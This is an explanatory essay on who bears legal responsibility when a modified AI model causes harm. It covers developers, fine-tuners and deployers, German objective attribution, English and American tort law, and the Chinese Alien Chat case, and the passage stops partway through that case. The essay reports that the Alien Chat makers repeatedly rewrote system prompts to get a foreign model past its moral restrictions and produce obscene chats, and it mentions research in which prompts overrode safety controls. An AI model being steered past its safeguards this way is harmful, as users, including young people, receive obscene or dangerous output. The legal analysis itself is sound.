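# Who is responsible when a modified AI model causes harm: the developer, the fine-tuner or the deployer

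## How a model passes from its developer to a fine-tuner and a deployer

Few companies build an AI product from start to finish. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts. Most firms therefore take a model that another company has trained, adapt it to their purpose, and sell the result, sometimes to another firm that offers it to the public. When such a product harms someone, a court or regulator has to decide which of these companies is responsible, and each can blame the others.

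Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, holds more than two million of them, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the models used in 3,859 applications to their relatives and found 109,211 models in total. About 90 per cent of these descend from 161 starting models. Most chains have no more than two rounds of retraining, but 42.8 per cent of the models that others had built on were themselves retrained versions of older ones. A firm that believes it is starting from an original model may therefore be using one that someone else has already retrained.

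### The three parties

Suppose a lab trains a large language model and releases it for general use. The model as released, before anyone else changes it, is a base model, and the lab is the base model developer. A small health-technology firm then trains the model further on thousands of consultation transcripts, so that it asks questions the way a triage nurse would. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it makes the firm a fine-tuner. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. A chain of clinics buys the firm's version, builds an app around it and offers the app to patients. The chain is the deployer because it offers and runs the finished application. It wraps the model, which means it adds instructions, documents, tools or filters without changing the weights.

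One evening a patient tells the app that her chest has felt tight since lunch. The app replies that it may be indigestion and suggests that she rest. She is having a heart attack, which she survives with lasting damage.

Any of the three companies may have caused the error, and the app's reply would look the same in each case. The lab's training data may have described heart attacks mostly as men experience them. The firm's transcripts may have come almost entirely from routine appointments. Or the clinic chain, worried about crowded emergency rooms, may have instructed the model to send patients to hospital only when the signs were unmistakable.

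In practice, other parties are also involved. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists the companies that supply computing power and data, the websites that distribute models, and the app stores. The paper uses "downstream developer" for everyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building software around it. Separating fine-tuners from deployers helps when assigning blame, because a fine-tuner alters the model and a deployer decides who will use it and for what.

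Developer, fine-tuner and deployer are roles, and one company can hold two of them. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched Composer 2, a programming model it had built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Cursor was therefore both fine-tuner and deployer. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor did not mention Moonshot's model at launch. Moonshot's staff discovered its use by examining Composer 2, and a Cursor co-founder then conceded that the omission was a mistake.

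The EU's AI Act uses the word "deployer" in a different sense. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe the Act's deployer as essentially a professional user. The clinic chain may instead count as a provider, because the app carries its name. A provider under the Act is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

### Ways of changing a model

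Hacker and Holweg order the possible changes from light to heavy. The lightest leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, the clinic chain writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the application gives the model before the patient's first message. It can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

With retrieval, the application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the patient's question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. This leaves the model unchanged, and the errors come from the documents. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a factory maintenance assistant that relies on an outdated manual and puts workers in danger. A clinic that forgot to remove an old leaflet on drug doses would have the same problem. Custom assistants combine instructions and documents using a tool from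 the developer, such as OpenAI's builder for custom versions of ChatGPT.

A firm can fine-tune a model by showing it questions with good answers, or by having people or another model rate its answers and training it towards the ones that score well. Full fine-tuning can change any of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is cheaper because, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains, the fine-tuner freezes the base model and trains only a small add-on file. That file works only with the exact version of the base model it was trained on, so whoever distributes it is relying on another company's product.

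Hacker and Holweg place distillation among the most extensive modifications. A company trains a new, smaller model with its own weights to imitate the answers of a larger one, for instance so that the health assistant can run on a phone without an internet connection.

| Change | What it alters | Who can see it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | The instructions and the randomness of replies | The deployer, and any host that receives the requests | Edit the text or reset the value |
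| Retrieval | The passages the model receives | The keeper of the documents; a host sees only the passages in each request | Correct or remove the document |
| Custom assistant | Instructions and documents held on a platform | Its maker and the platform | Either can delete it |
| Full fine-tuning | The weights | The fine-tuner knows the data and method; others can only test the behaviour | Go back to a saved copy of the base model |
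| LoRA | A separate add-on file | The fine-tuner; others with the file can tell that it exists but cannot read off its effects | Remove the file, if nobody has merged it into the weights |
| Distillation | Produces a new model | Whoever trained it; a host may notice the mass of queries | Withdraw the new model |

This order ranks the parties by how much of the model each has changed, which is a poor guide to how much danger each has added. The clinic chain's single sentence about hospital referrals could do more damage than months of careful fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite research in which prompts alone overrode the safety controls of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Smaller companies can also change a model heavily, because the fine-tuning methods in another study they cite typically cost less than one per cent of the original training.

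Patients, at the end of the chain, usually see none of this. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, reports that in January 2026 it and the consumer group U.S. PIRG led a letter to the makers of AI toys from more than 100 organisations, researchers and family members. The letter complained that buyers could not find out enough about which language models the toys contained. Business customers may know little more. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that take fine-tuned models from public collections and must decide whether to deploy, block or repair them without knowing in full how the supplier made them.

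### Hosted access and open weights

How much the developer can do after release depends on where the model's weights are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models released with their data and code. The most important distinction for responsibility is between models accessed through someone else's servers and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

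With hosted access, the clinic's app sends each patient's message to the host's servers and receives a reply. Fine-tuning can be hosted too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the firm supplies its data, the retrained model stays on the provider's machines, and the firm pays a fee for use. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model, but it has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

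In November 2025, OpenAI revoked the Singapore toymaker FoloToy's access to its models for violating its policies, Michigan Public (2025) reported. FoloToy sold a talking teddy bear, Kumma, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Researchers at PIRG had found that the bear explained how to find and light matches and would talk in depth about sex. Later that month, FoloToy announced that sales would restart, and Futurism found two newer OpenAI models among those customers could choose for the bear. A host can therefore cut off a customer, but in this case OpenAI acted after outsiders had tested the toy, and the suspension appears to have been brief.

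A host also decides how long a fine-tuned model stays available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. If the health firm had built its product there, OpenAI would decide when the product stopped working.

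The host and the developer can be different companies. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, offered existing customers further fine-tuning of two OpenAI models on Microsoft's service. Open-weight models can also have a host. Cursor worked on Kimi K2.5 through the servers of a third company, Fireworks, under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. An investigator therefore has to find out who could switch the model off, and cannot infer it from who trained the model.

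When the fine-tuner downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, no one upstream can shut the model off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by the Chinese model developer Z.AI, acknowledges that after an open release the developer can neither observe how people use the model nor trace a particular misuse to its source, and that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can deter casual users by taking a model down, but this does not remove copies already stored elsewhere.

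Suppose the clinic chain reports the heart-attack case to the lab. If the lab hosts the model, it could add a filter for chest pain for every customer that same week. If the firm had downloaded the weights, the lab could publish a better version, but the firm would decide whether to adopt it.

Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that a regulator could give the developer the main responsibility for finding and addressing risks when customers only send queries to the developer's servers. In that case, only the developer can alter the model, and it can forbid and even monitor particular uses. The argument is persuasive for fixing problems but weaker for detecting them, because a developer can control a model without knowing the setting in which it is used. Tse and colleagues observe that even hosts have a narrow view of what happens downstream. A lab may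 see a message about chest pain without knowing whether a patient, a nursing student or a novelist wrote it. Williams and colleagues add that a modifier who has the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one who fine-tunes through a host.

### Why "it would not have happened without them" is not enough

A party can be legally responsible in more than one sense. It may have a regulatory duty, such as testing or documenting a model, that applies whether or not anyone is harmed. It may be civilly liable, which means it must compensate the person harmed. Or it may be criminally guilty, which means it has committed an offence for which the state may punish it.

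To decide liability, or guilt where the offence includes a harmful result, lawyers usually start with but-for causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the party's conduct. Without the lab there would have been no model, without the firm no health version of it, and without the clinic chain no app. The company that rented computers to the lab and the nephew who told the patient to try the app are also causes in this sense. Because all of them meet the test, it cannot identify who should pay.

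The same question can also lead us to excuse someone too easily. Suppose the firm would have used a rival base model, equally weak on heart attacks, if the lab had released nothing. The patient would then have received the same bad advice without the lab. Whether the lab counted as a cause would depend on what its competitors offered, which has little to do with how carefully the lab worked.

Testing can help show whether fine-tuning caused a harmful output. Hacker and Holweg treat every output as the joint product of the developer's work and the customiser's, and they recommend keeping the base model so that investigators can separate the two contributions. In paired testing, investigators run the same inputs through the base model and the modified one. If the base model's reply advises a patient to call an ambulance and the modified model's reply advises her to rest, the fine-tuning made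 the difference, although a single comparison proves little because replies vary from run to run. The method needs copies of both models as they were on the day of the harm. Brown points to research that recommends time-stamped snapshots for this purpose, a practice that already exists for self-driving vehicles.

Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable, where the base model behaves well under standard tests, to place the fault with the customisation or the use, with exceptions such as a developer's failure to warn of known limitations. That inference is less secure than the test results themselves, because two changes can be harmless apart and harmful together, as when a model fine-tuned on transcripts full of reassurance is given a system prompt that discourages referrals. Tying a harm to a particular modification is also difficult in practice, which Williams and colleagues suggest may partly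 explain why they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers.

Even a complete proof would show which change mattered but not whether the party that made it had done anything wrong. The firm may have taken every reasonable precaution with its transcripts. Two further tests address this. The first is whether a party created or raised a risk that the law disapproves of, and that same risk came about. The second is whether the rule the party broke was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

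## The risk-creation test and the protective-purpose test

Both tests come from objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*), a doctrine of German criminal law. Lawyers developed it because causation alone would make too many people responsible, including the nephew who recommended the health app. *Übersicht*, a University of Freiburg teaching outline by Kunovic, Schäfer and Wache, describes what the doctrine adds as a value judgement about whether the harm can be treated as a person's own work. English, American and other European courts use similar tests under other names when they decide who must pay compensation.

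### Objective attribution in German law

Leu (2022), in *Kritik der objektiven Zurechnung*, traces the idea to Karl Larenz, who in 1927 searched Hegel's philosophy for a way to separate a person's own deed from accident. Three years later Richard Honig brought it into criminal law. Honig argued that causation is a matter of fact, and that whether a causal link matters in law is a separate judgement. An outcome counted as someone's doing, Honig held, only if that person could have foreseen it and steered events towards or away from it. The few German writers who used these ideas under the Nazis mostly left out Honig's name, because Honig was Jewish and the regime banned citing Jewish authors.

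The modern doctrine began with an essay by Claus Roxin in a volume honouring Honig. Roxin described types of case in which we should not attribute a harm to the person who caused it. Another German scholar, Rudolphi, supplied the formula that textbooks now repeat. A harm is attributable to the person who caused it only if their conduct created or increased a danger the law disapproves of, and that same danger resulted in the harm.

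Kunovic and colleagues sort the cases that fail this formula into groups, each with a textbook example. They add that textbooks arrange the groups differently and that German courts often treat the same problems as questions of intent.

In some of these cases the person never created a disapproved danger. Selling sharp knives is a permitted risk, as are ordinary driving and the proper running of a dangerous plant. A shopkeeper can foresee that a knife may be used in a stabbing, but people could not live together if the law forbade everything that might go wrong. Someone who deflects a blow from a victim's head to the shoulder helps cause the shoulder injury but leaves the victim better off. A drug dealer whose customer freely chooses to take the risk is not punishable for the harm the customer suffers, because offences against the person protect people from others and not from themselves.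 This rule does not apply when the dealer understands the danger much better than the customer does.

In other cases the person did create a disapproved danger, but something else led to the harm. An attacker injures a man so badly that he cannot move, and lightning kills him in the storm that follows. The attacker is responsible for the injury but not for the death, because the lightning was a freak event. In another example, a driver speeds through a village and kills a drunk man who staggers into the road. If a driver keeping to the limit might have killed him too, most German scholars say that the death cannot be attributed to the speeding. A minority would hold the driver responsible because speeding raised the risk.

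Under the protective-purpose test, someone who breaks a rule is liable only for the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. For example, a driver speeds on the motorway from Berlin and reaches Freiburg half an hour early. There, while driving within the limit, he hits a child who runs into the street and whom he has no chance of avoiding. He would not have been near the child if he had obeyed the motorway limit, but that limit exists to prevent accidents on the motorway, not to delay drivers' arrival in Freiburg. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, adds the example of a drunk driver who kills a cyclist after the cyclist makes a sudden turn. If a sober driver could not have avoided the collision either, the drunk driver is not liable for negligence, despite having broken a serious rule.

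In the most important example for AI, a man carelessly leaves a highly toxic pesticide open at home, and his wife uses it to murder someone. His carelessness helped to cause the death, but his wife's free decision created a new risk that she alone controlled. Her decision is an intervening act, so the death is normally not attributed to him. On the prevailing view, only a deliberate act by the later person has this effect.

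Kunovic and colleagues give two exceptions. The man remains responsible if he created the danger by breaking a safety rule meant to guard against other people's deliberate or careless wrongdoing. He also remains responsible if the later person's conduct is so closely tied to the original danger that it seems typical of it. If the law required him to lock the pesticide away so that nobody could use it as a weapon, the murder would be exactly what the rule was meant to prevent, and he could not avoid responsibility by blaming his wife. Similarly, a developer or deployer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the user if it broke a duty to prevent what the user did.

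### Counterparts in English, American and European law

The classic English case is *Gorris v Scott*, decided in 1874. According to Petersen's *Gorris v. Scott*, Gorris hired Scott to carry sheep by ship, and a storm washed them overboard. An order under the *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869* required ships bringing animals from foreign ports to keep them in pens, and LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2019) notes that it specified the pens' size and flooring. Gorris argued that he lost the sheep because Scott had not complied. His claim failed. Pens might well have kept the sheep on board, but the Act's purpose, according to its preamble, was to prevent contagious diseases among animals, and these sheep had drowned. The rule usually drawn from the case is that courts determine the scope of a statutory duty from the statute's language and context. Gorris would have had a much better argument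 from the same breach if the sheep had caught an infection from animals that Scott should have kept apart.

The American Law Institute's restatements organise US law for judges and lawyers. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to physical harms that result "from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", that is, wrongful in civil law. Zipursky's *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* illustrates this rule with a father who hands a loaded gun to his child, who drops it on someone's foot. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because it may go off, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable for that injury.

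Zipursky uses the same example to distinguish this rule from foreseeability, which many American courts use instead. Anyone can foresee that a child may drop something heavy, so the father would be liable if foreseeability were the only test. Under section 29, a court first lists the harms that could have made the conduct wrongful and then checks whether the actual harm is one of them.

German lawyers would divide this reasoning into two steps, but for ordinary carelessness the steps are nearly the same, because the general duty to take care exists to prevent the very risks that make conduct careless. The protective-purpose test adds more when a party has broken a specific rule, such as the order about pens, because lawmakers may have had only one danger in mind.

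Not everyone accepts that American courts follow section 29. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, argues that drafters of the restatements have long tried to make the match between harm and risk the only limit on liability, but that the results of actual cases do not fit this rule. Wright finds three separate limits. A defendant is not liable if the harm would have happened without any wrongdoing, if a superseding cause (roughly, an intervening act or an "act of God") produced it, or if it was not part of how one of the original risks played out.

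The difference matters for harm that follows the first injury. Suppose the patient survives her heart attack but catches a dangerous infection in intensive care. Infection was hardly among the risks that made the app's advice careless, so a strict match between harm and risk might exclude it. Wright would ask whether the hazards created by the heart attack had passed by the time she caught the infection. The infection could count because those hazards had not passed.

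Scholars in the European Group on Tort Law have proposed a more flexible approach in the *Principles of European Tort Law*. They drafted the Principles as a model for legislatures and a basis for discussion, so no court is bound by them. Article 3:201 lists factors for deciding how far liability should reach. *Digest of European Tort Law* (Winiger, Askeland and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lithuania's Supreme Court has used three of them since 2007 without citing the Principles: whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the damage, the nature and value of the interest at stake, and the protective purpose of the broken rule. The digest also reports that Lithuanian lawyers have never really discussed the theory behind protective purpose. Its inclusion in the court's list is therefore weak evidence that it decides cases there.

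A Lithuanian case in the digest also shows a limit of the exception in the poison example. A rule that guards against other people's violence helps a victim only if someone broke it. In 2004 a man with paranoid schizophrenia shot dead a twelve-year-old girl. Her mother sued the state and the city of Vilnius, arguing that the health services had failed to control his treatment. The law allowed doctors to hold a patient who was severely ill and likely to cause serious harm, so it was plainly meant in part to protect others. But the Court of Appeal found in 2013 that the doctors who saw him in the months before the shooting had noticed no decline, and that nobody had broken the law on holding patients.

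### Permitted risk and reliance on others

The idea of permitted risk grew out of industrialisation. Kızılırmak repeats a report, which he could not confirm, that a Munich court in 1861 considered railways unlawful because they were dangerous. By 1871 the jurist Carl Ludwig von Bar was arguing that society needs some dangerous operations even though statistics show that they will kill people. Alexander Löffler proposed in 1895 that the law allow a risky activity if the public interest in it outweighs the danger. Karl Binding added in 1919 that nobody deserves blame for a risk they could avoid only by giving up a useful activity altogether.

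On the prevailing view, the permission covers the harm as well as the activity. A careful driver who injures someone is not guilty merely because driving is dangerous. It would make little sense to permit driving and then punish careful drivers whenever its known dangers led to harm.

However, the permission depends on taking due care, which becomes more demanding as technology improves. Kızılırmak imagines a self-driving car that relies on cameras alone and is 90 per cent safer than a human driver. He argues that if more sensors would raise that figure to 95 per cent, the manufacturer must fit them, whatever their cost or effect on the car's appearance. One could object that this leaves no room for weighing expense, which is part of deciding what care is reasonable. But his main point, that being safer than a human is not a complete defence, is persuasive. Autonomous systems replace some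 human errors with errors that few humans would make. The maker of a health app that gives better advice than most patients' own guesses could still be careless if it skipped an inexpensive test of whether the app misses heart attacks.

Kızılırmak treats compliance with official standards as a sign that a party has taken due care, but a court may reject that sign if the party could foresee harm that the standard did not address. The shopkeeper who sells knives is an easy case, because everyone knows what a knife can do. It is much harder to decide whether releasing open weights is a permitted risk.

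Under the related principle of reliance, someone who follows the rules may assume that others will too, unless there are clear signs that they will not. The principle began in traffic law, where a driver with right of way may slow down sensibly and cross a junction without stopping to check that every other driver will give way. In 1979 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it to an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate their work properly.

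Kızılırmak sets several limits on when a person may rely on others. A person may not rely on someone who is visibly drunk, inexperienced or breaking the rules, or count on others to make up for his or her own carelessness. The principle also does not protect someone whose job is to supervise others or prevent their misconduct. This last limit closely resembles the exception in the poison case, because a party with a duty to guard against misuse cannot excuse itself by saying that it expected people to behave.

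A company that assembles a product may rely on its suppliers, but it still has some work of its own to do. A carmaker may generally assume that a supplier's chips work if they have passed reasonable tests, because it may lack the means to inspect them as their maker would. But it would be careless to release the finished car without any inspection. Kızılırmak discusses a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which one factor was how another company's camera had been integrated into the car. He concludes that both companies had duties, but that Tesla was responsible for testing the combination.

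He allows less reliance in open-source development, where contributors work independently and no contract divides up the tasks. He thinks whoever uses the final system should review all of it thoroughly. A competent programmer can review source code this way, but nobody can review a model's billions of numerical weights line by line. A clinic that downloads a model can still test how it behaves. For models, it makes more sense to require users to test for the intended use and ask the supplier what it changed.

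### Four questions

Taken together, these rules give four questions to ask about each party:

1. Did the party's conduct cause the harm?
2. Did that conduct create or raise a risk that the law disapproves of?
3. Did that risk come about, or did an intervening act or a freak event replace it with another?
4. Did the duty that the party broke exist to prevent this kind of harm, arising in this way?

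Questions 2 and 3 make up the risk-creation test, and question 4 is the protective-purpose test. These tests combine elements from several legal systems, so a court would use its own country's version. Permitted risk and reliance belong mainly to question 2, because they help determine which risks the law disapproves of.

Suppose investigators use paired testing in the case of the patient with the tight chest, running her message through each version a few hundred times. The lab's base model produces advice to call an ambulance in most runs, and the firm's fine-tuned version does so in about half. Once the clinic chain's system prompt is added, the app almost never does.

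The clinic chain has the weakest position. Without its instruction on referrals, the patient would probably have received better advice on at least some runs, and the comparison points to the instruction as a likely cause. Keeping emergency rooms clear is a legitimate aim, but a careful operator would have checked how the instruction affected replies to messages about chest pain, so the chain raised a disapproved risk. That risk was a missed emergency, which is both what happened and what the chain's duty of care towards patients exists to prevent.

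Those in the chain cannot use the drug dealer's defence by arguing that she chose to rest, because she did not know how dangerous resting was. She used the app because she expected its advice to be better informed than her own judgment, and they were far better placed to find out how reliable the app was.

The firm created a disapproved risk if it sold its model for triage after training it almost entirely on routine appointments and never testing it on emergencies. On the prevailing German view, the firm could not rely on the chain's instruction as an intervening act, because the chain was careless and did not intend harm. The firm would have a stronger defence if it had warned customers not to tighten the threshold for referral and had tested the model without an instruction to do so. It could then argue that it relied on the chain to follow the warning, unless it knew that clinics often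 ignored it.

The lab's responsibility depends largely on what it knew and what it promised. If it released a general-purpose model after sensible tests and said clearly that the model was unsuitable for diagnosis, it probably took a permitted risk. It could also rely on a health-technology firm to test a health product. The answer would change if the lab's own tests had shown that the model often missed heart attacks in women and the lab had still recommended it for triage. Leu reports that many supporters of objective attribution consider such special knowledge when they judge whether someone created a disapproved risk. Critics object that knowledge belongs under intent, but both sides would treat it as relevant at some stage of the analysis.

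More than one party can therefore be responsible for the same injury. Kızılırmak discusses a developer that lets other companies customise its language model through an API, an interface that connects programs. If both companies were careless, neither can avoid responsibility by showing that the harm would not have happened if the other had been careful, because otherwise a victim of two careless companies could end up worse off than a victim of one.

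The questions can also identify nobody. For Kızılırmak, the main difficulty is the case where no single party was careless but their contributions together did harm. The firm's reassuring transcripts and the chain's system prompt could be such a case, unless someone had a duty to test the two together. The Tesla example suggests that this duty should usually fall on the deployer, the first company to have the whole product.

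Changing the facts shows what questions 3 and 4 add:

- **A freak event.** The patient follows the advice to rest, and a lorry crashes through her bedroom wall. The bad advice put her in bed, but the danger of bad medical advice is untreated illness.
- **A deliberate intruder.** A former employee of the clinic chain logs in and rewrites the system prompt in order to hurt patients. This is normally an intervening act. If the chain had broken a security rule by leaving the old password active, however, it would remain responsible, because the rule exists to keep out people like this.
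- **The wrong kind of rule.** The firm skips a compulsory privacy review and launches two weeks early, and the heart attack falls within those two weeks. A review would have delayed the launch, just as slower driving would have delayed the arrival in Freiburg. But the review exists to protect patients' data, so the firm's failure to carry it out does not make it responsible for the heart attack.

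A harder problem arises because language models make mistakes at a certain rate. Suppose the firm's careless version misses 10 per cent of heart attacks, and a carefully tested version would miss 3 per cent, all of which the careless version also misses. If the careless version missed a patient's heart attack, there is a 30 per cent chance that the careful version would have missed it too. On the majority view about the speeding driver in the village, that doubt is enough to acquit the firm of causing her injury by negligence. Scholars who think raising the risk is enough would convict. A civil court that requires proof only that causation is more likely than not would find against the firm, because there is a 70 per cent chance that careful testing would have saved her.

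### Objections

In *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, Stapleton criticizes the *Restatement* for never defining its most basic term, "creates a risk". The *Restatement* presumes that people owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm and owe none when it does not. An earlier draft said that any conduct which causes harm must have created a risk. Stapleton shows that this is wrong with the example of someone who walks past a stranger's baby drowning in a puddle. The passer-by is a but-for cause of the death, but courts across the common-law world agree that the passer-by owed the baby no duty.

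She then works out a definition from the drafters' examples. Conduct creates a risk if it is a positive act that increases the total physical danger others face, compared with not acting. Supplying a product or handing someone a weapon qualifies. The person need not know about the danger, and the harm may come years later. Her definition concerns when a duty arises rather than how far liability extends, but it also makes question 2 more precise. The lab, the firm and the clinic chain all created risks under this definition when they supplied or ran their products. The definition does not settle whether the law disapproves of those risks.

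The right comparison is somewhat uncertain. The *Restatement* notes that customers of a shop that stays open in a dangerous neighbourhood might have faced an equal risk of attack elsewhere. The lab could similarly argue that the firm might have used an equally weak rival model. The best reply is that the comparison should exclude other careless suppliers, just as a motorist who runs someone over cannot plead that the next car would have done the same.

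Stapleton also finds the *Restatement* unclear about people who leave something dangerous within reach. For example, a shopkeeper might put a gun in a locked box on a high shelf and leave it there for years. Stapleton has no doubt that courts would expect continuing care, but leaving the gun there is hard to describe as a positive act. A company that leaves an old, faulty version of a model on a download page is more like the shopkeeper, whereas one that hosts a model acts each time its servers answer a request.

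Another objection is that a court can choose a rule's purpose after it knows what happened. A judge can describe the purpose broadly to help the victim or narrowly to protect the defendant. The claim in *Gorris v Scott* failed because the court described the purpose as preventing disease, but "bringing animals safely to port" would have supported it. Leu reports that critics make a similar complaint about objective attribution as a whole, saying that its criteria depend so heavily on value judgements that they become vague or even arbitrary. The German scholar Eric Hilgendorf called the doctrine a kind of lumber room for unsolved problems.

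Courts can find evidence of a rule's purpose. The 1869 Act stated its purpose in the preamble, before Gorris's sheep drowned. A court can also ask which dangers the rule's requirements would reduce. These checks work well for narrow rules but poorly for broad ones. If a developer's usage policy says only that customers must use the model "safely", almost any injury falls within its purpose, so the protective-purpose test excludes very little. The purpose of a rule requiring a human clinician to review advice about chest pain is much clearer.

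The most serious objection is that the tests cannot establish what anyone's duties are. Leu cites the German scholar Hans Joachim Hirsch, who argued that a prohibition cannot be its own precondition. If conduct is wrongful because it creates a disapproved risk, and the risk is disapproved because the conduct is wrongful, the reasoning is circular. Wolfgang Frisch makes the related criticism that the doctrine confuses whether conduct was forbidden with whether its result is attributable.

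Keeping the questions apart removes most of the circularity. The duties of the lab, the firm and the clinic chain must first be established from another source, which could be a statute such as the EU's AI Act, a technical standard or the general duty of care. The tests can then show whether a breach of those duties is connected to the injury in the right way. They cannot supply missing duties, and for modified AI models many of the duties are new or disputed. Two people who agree on every fact about the health app and on all four questions may still reach different conclusions about the lab's responsibility, because they disagree about how much testing a general-purpose developer owes to patients it will never meet.

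## Alien Chat: criminal convictions for instructions given to another company's model

In the Alien Chat case, a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison sentences in December 2026 for two people who had built a chat app. Users typed the messages, and a foreign company's language model generated the replies. Chinese criminal law clearly prohibits producing or disseminating obscene material for profit, so the dispute was over who had produced the material.

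### From launch to final judgment

Alien Chat let people talk to AI characters, and its makers marketed it to young people as a source of companionship and emotional support. They began work in May 2023, connected the app to a language model from abroad and put it on app stores in June. According to a 扬子晚报 report summarising the first judgment, *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), they wrote and rewrote the system prompts to get past the model's moral restrictions. They also attracted users with a ranking of popular characters and a reward scheme for authors.

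The two defendants were deployers who had built a service on another company's model. The reported findings concern prompts and don't suggest that anyone changed the model's weights. The case can sound like one about fine-tuning because Chinese headlines call the defendants AI developers and the first court said they had trained the AI to produce obscene output.

In April 2024, police detained the pair, whom the press calls by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, after users complained, and the service stopped. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit. One received a four-year prison sentence and the other received 18 months. Both appealed.

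The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to consider expert evidence. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang had asked for AI specialists to testify and wanted experiments on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. A second hearing followed on 21 May. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* for the *Beijing News*, reports that the court's final judgment on 3 December left both sentences unchanged but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit.

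### The evidence and the defence

By the time of the arrests, the app had about 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of their 12,495 chats (29 per cent) obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a few determined people misused an innocent app, because the sampled users averaged 83 chats each and a single obscene one was enough to count. Better evidence is that the 141 users averaged about 26 obscene chats each, although some heavy users may have raised that average. The sample also excludes the roughly 92,000 people who never paid. It shows that sexual content was a regular part of the paid service, but not who started it.

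The first court treated the wording of the makers' prompts as proof of intent. In general terms, the prompts permitted explicit material and released the model from moral and legal limits. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports the court's finding that the model would not have kept generating obscene content if the makers had not repeatedly changed the prompts. Investigators concluded that the makers changed them to make sexual conversation smoother, not to improve performance. The makers' review system covered only the characters' background descriptions, and nobody properly checked what users wrote or what the model replied.

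The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* gives the fullest account of Zhou's argument. Zhou said Wang had not intended to make a pornographic chatbot and had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou also argued that the foreign models of the time were prone to sexual replies anyway, and that users had steered the conversations, which were private. Zhou thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been fairer to a start-up, "especially since we didn't develop the base model".

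### Producing, disseminating or both

Police, prosecutors and judges had trouble deciding what the offence was. From 刘's account of the proceedings against Wang, the sequence was as follows:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of information networks |
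| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| First judgment, September 2025 | Producing |
| Final judgment, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

The choice of charge matters for attribution because someone can disseminate material that another person made, whereas a conviction for producing it treats the content as the defendant's own work. The prosecutors' charge of dissemination would have avoided most of the argument about authorship. But each chat had gone to only one user, so the first court accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination and convicted for production instead. In its view, the makers had played a decisive role in what the model wrote, and Chinese rules on generative AI make a service provider responsible as the producer of generated content.

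The *Beijing News* report does not give the appeal court's reasons for adding dissemination. The court may have reasoned that a service spreads obscene material when it supplies obscene chats to thousands of paying strangers, even if no two customers read the same text.

### The makers, the users and the model's developer

The experiment Zhou proposed would have set too high a standard for proving causation, because a prompt can cause obscene replies without producing them every time. Testing the original and edited system prompts on the same messages would be more useful, provided some messages asked for sexual content and others did not.

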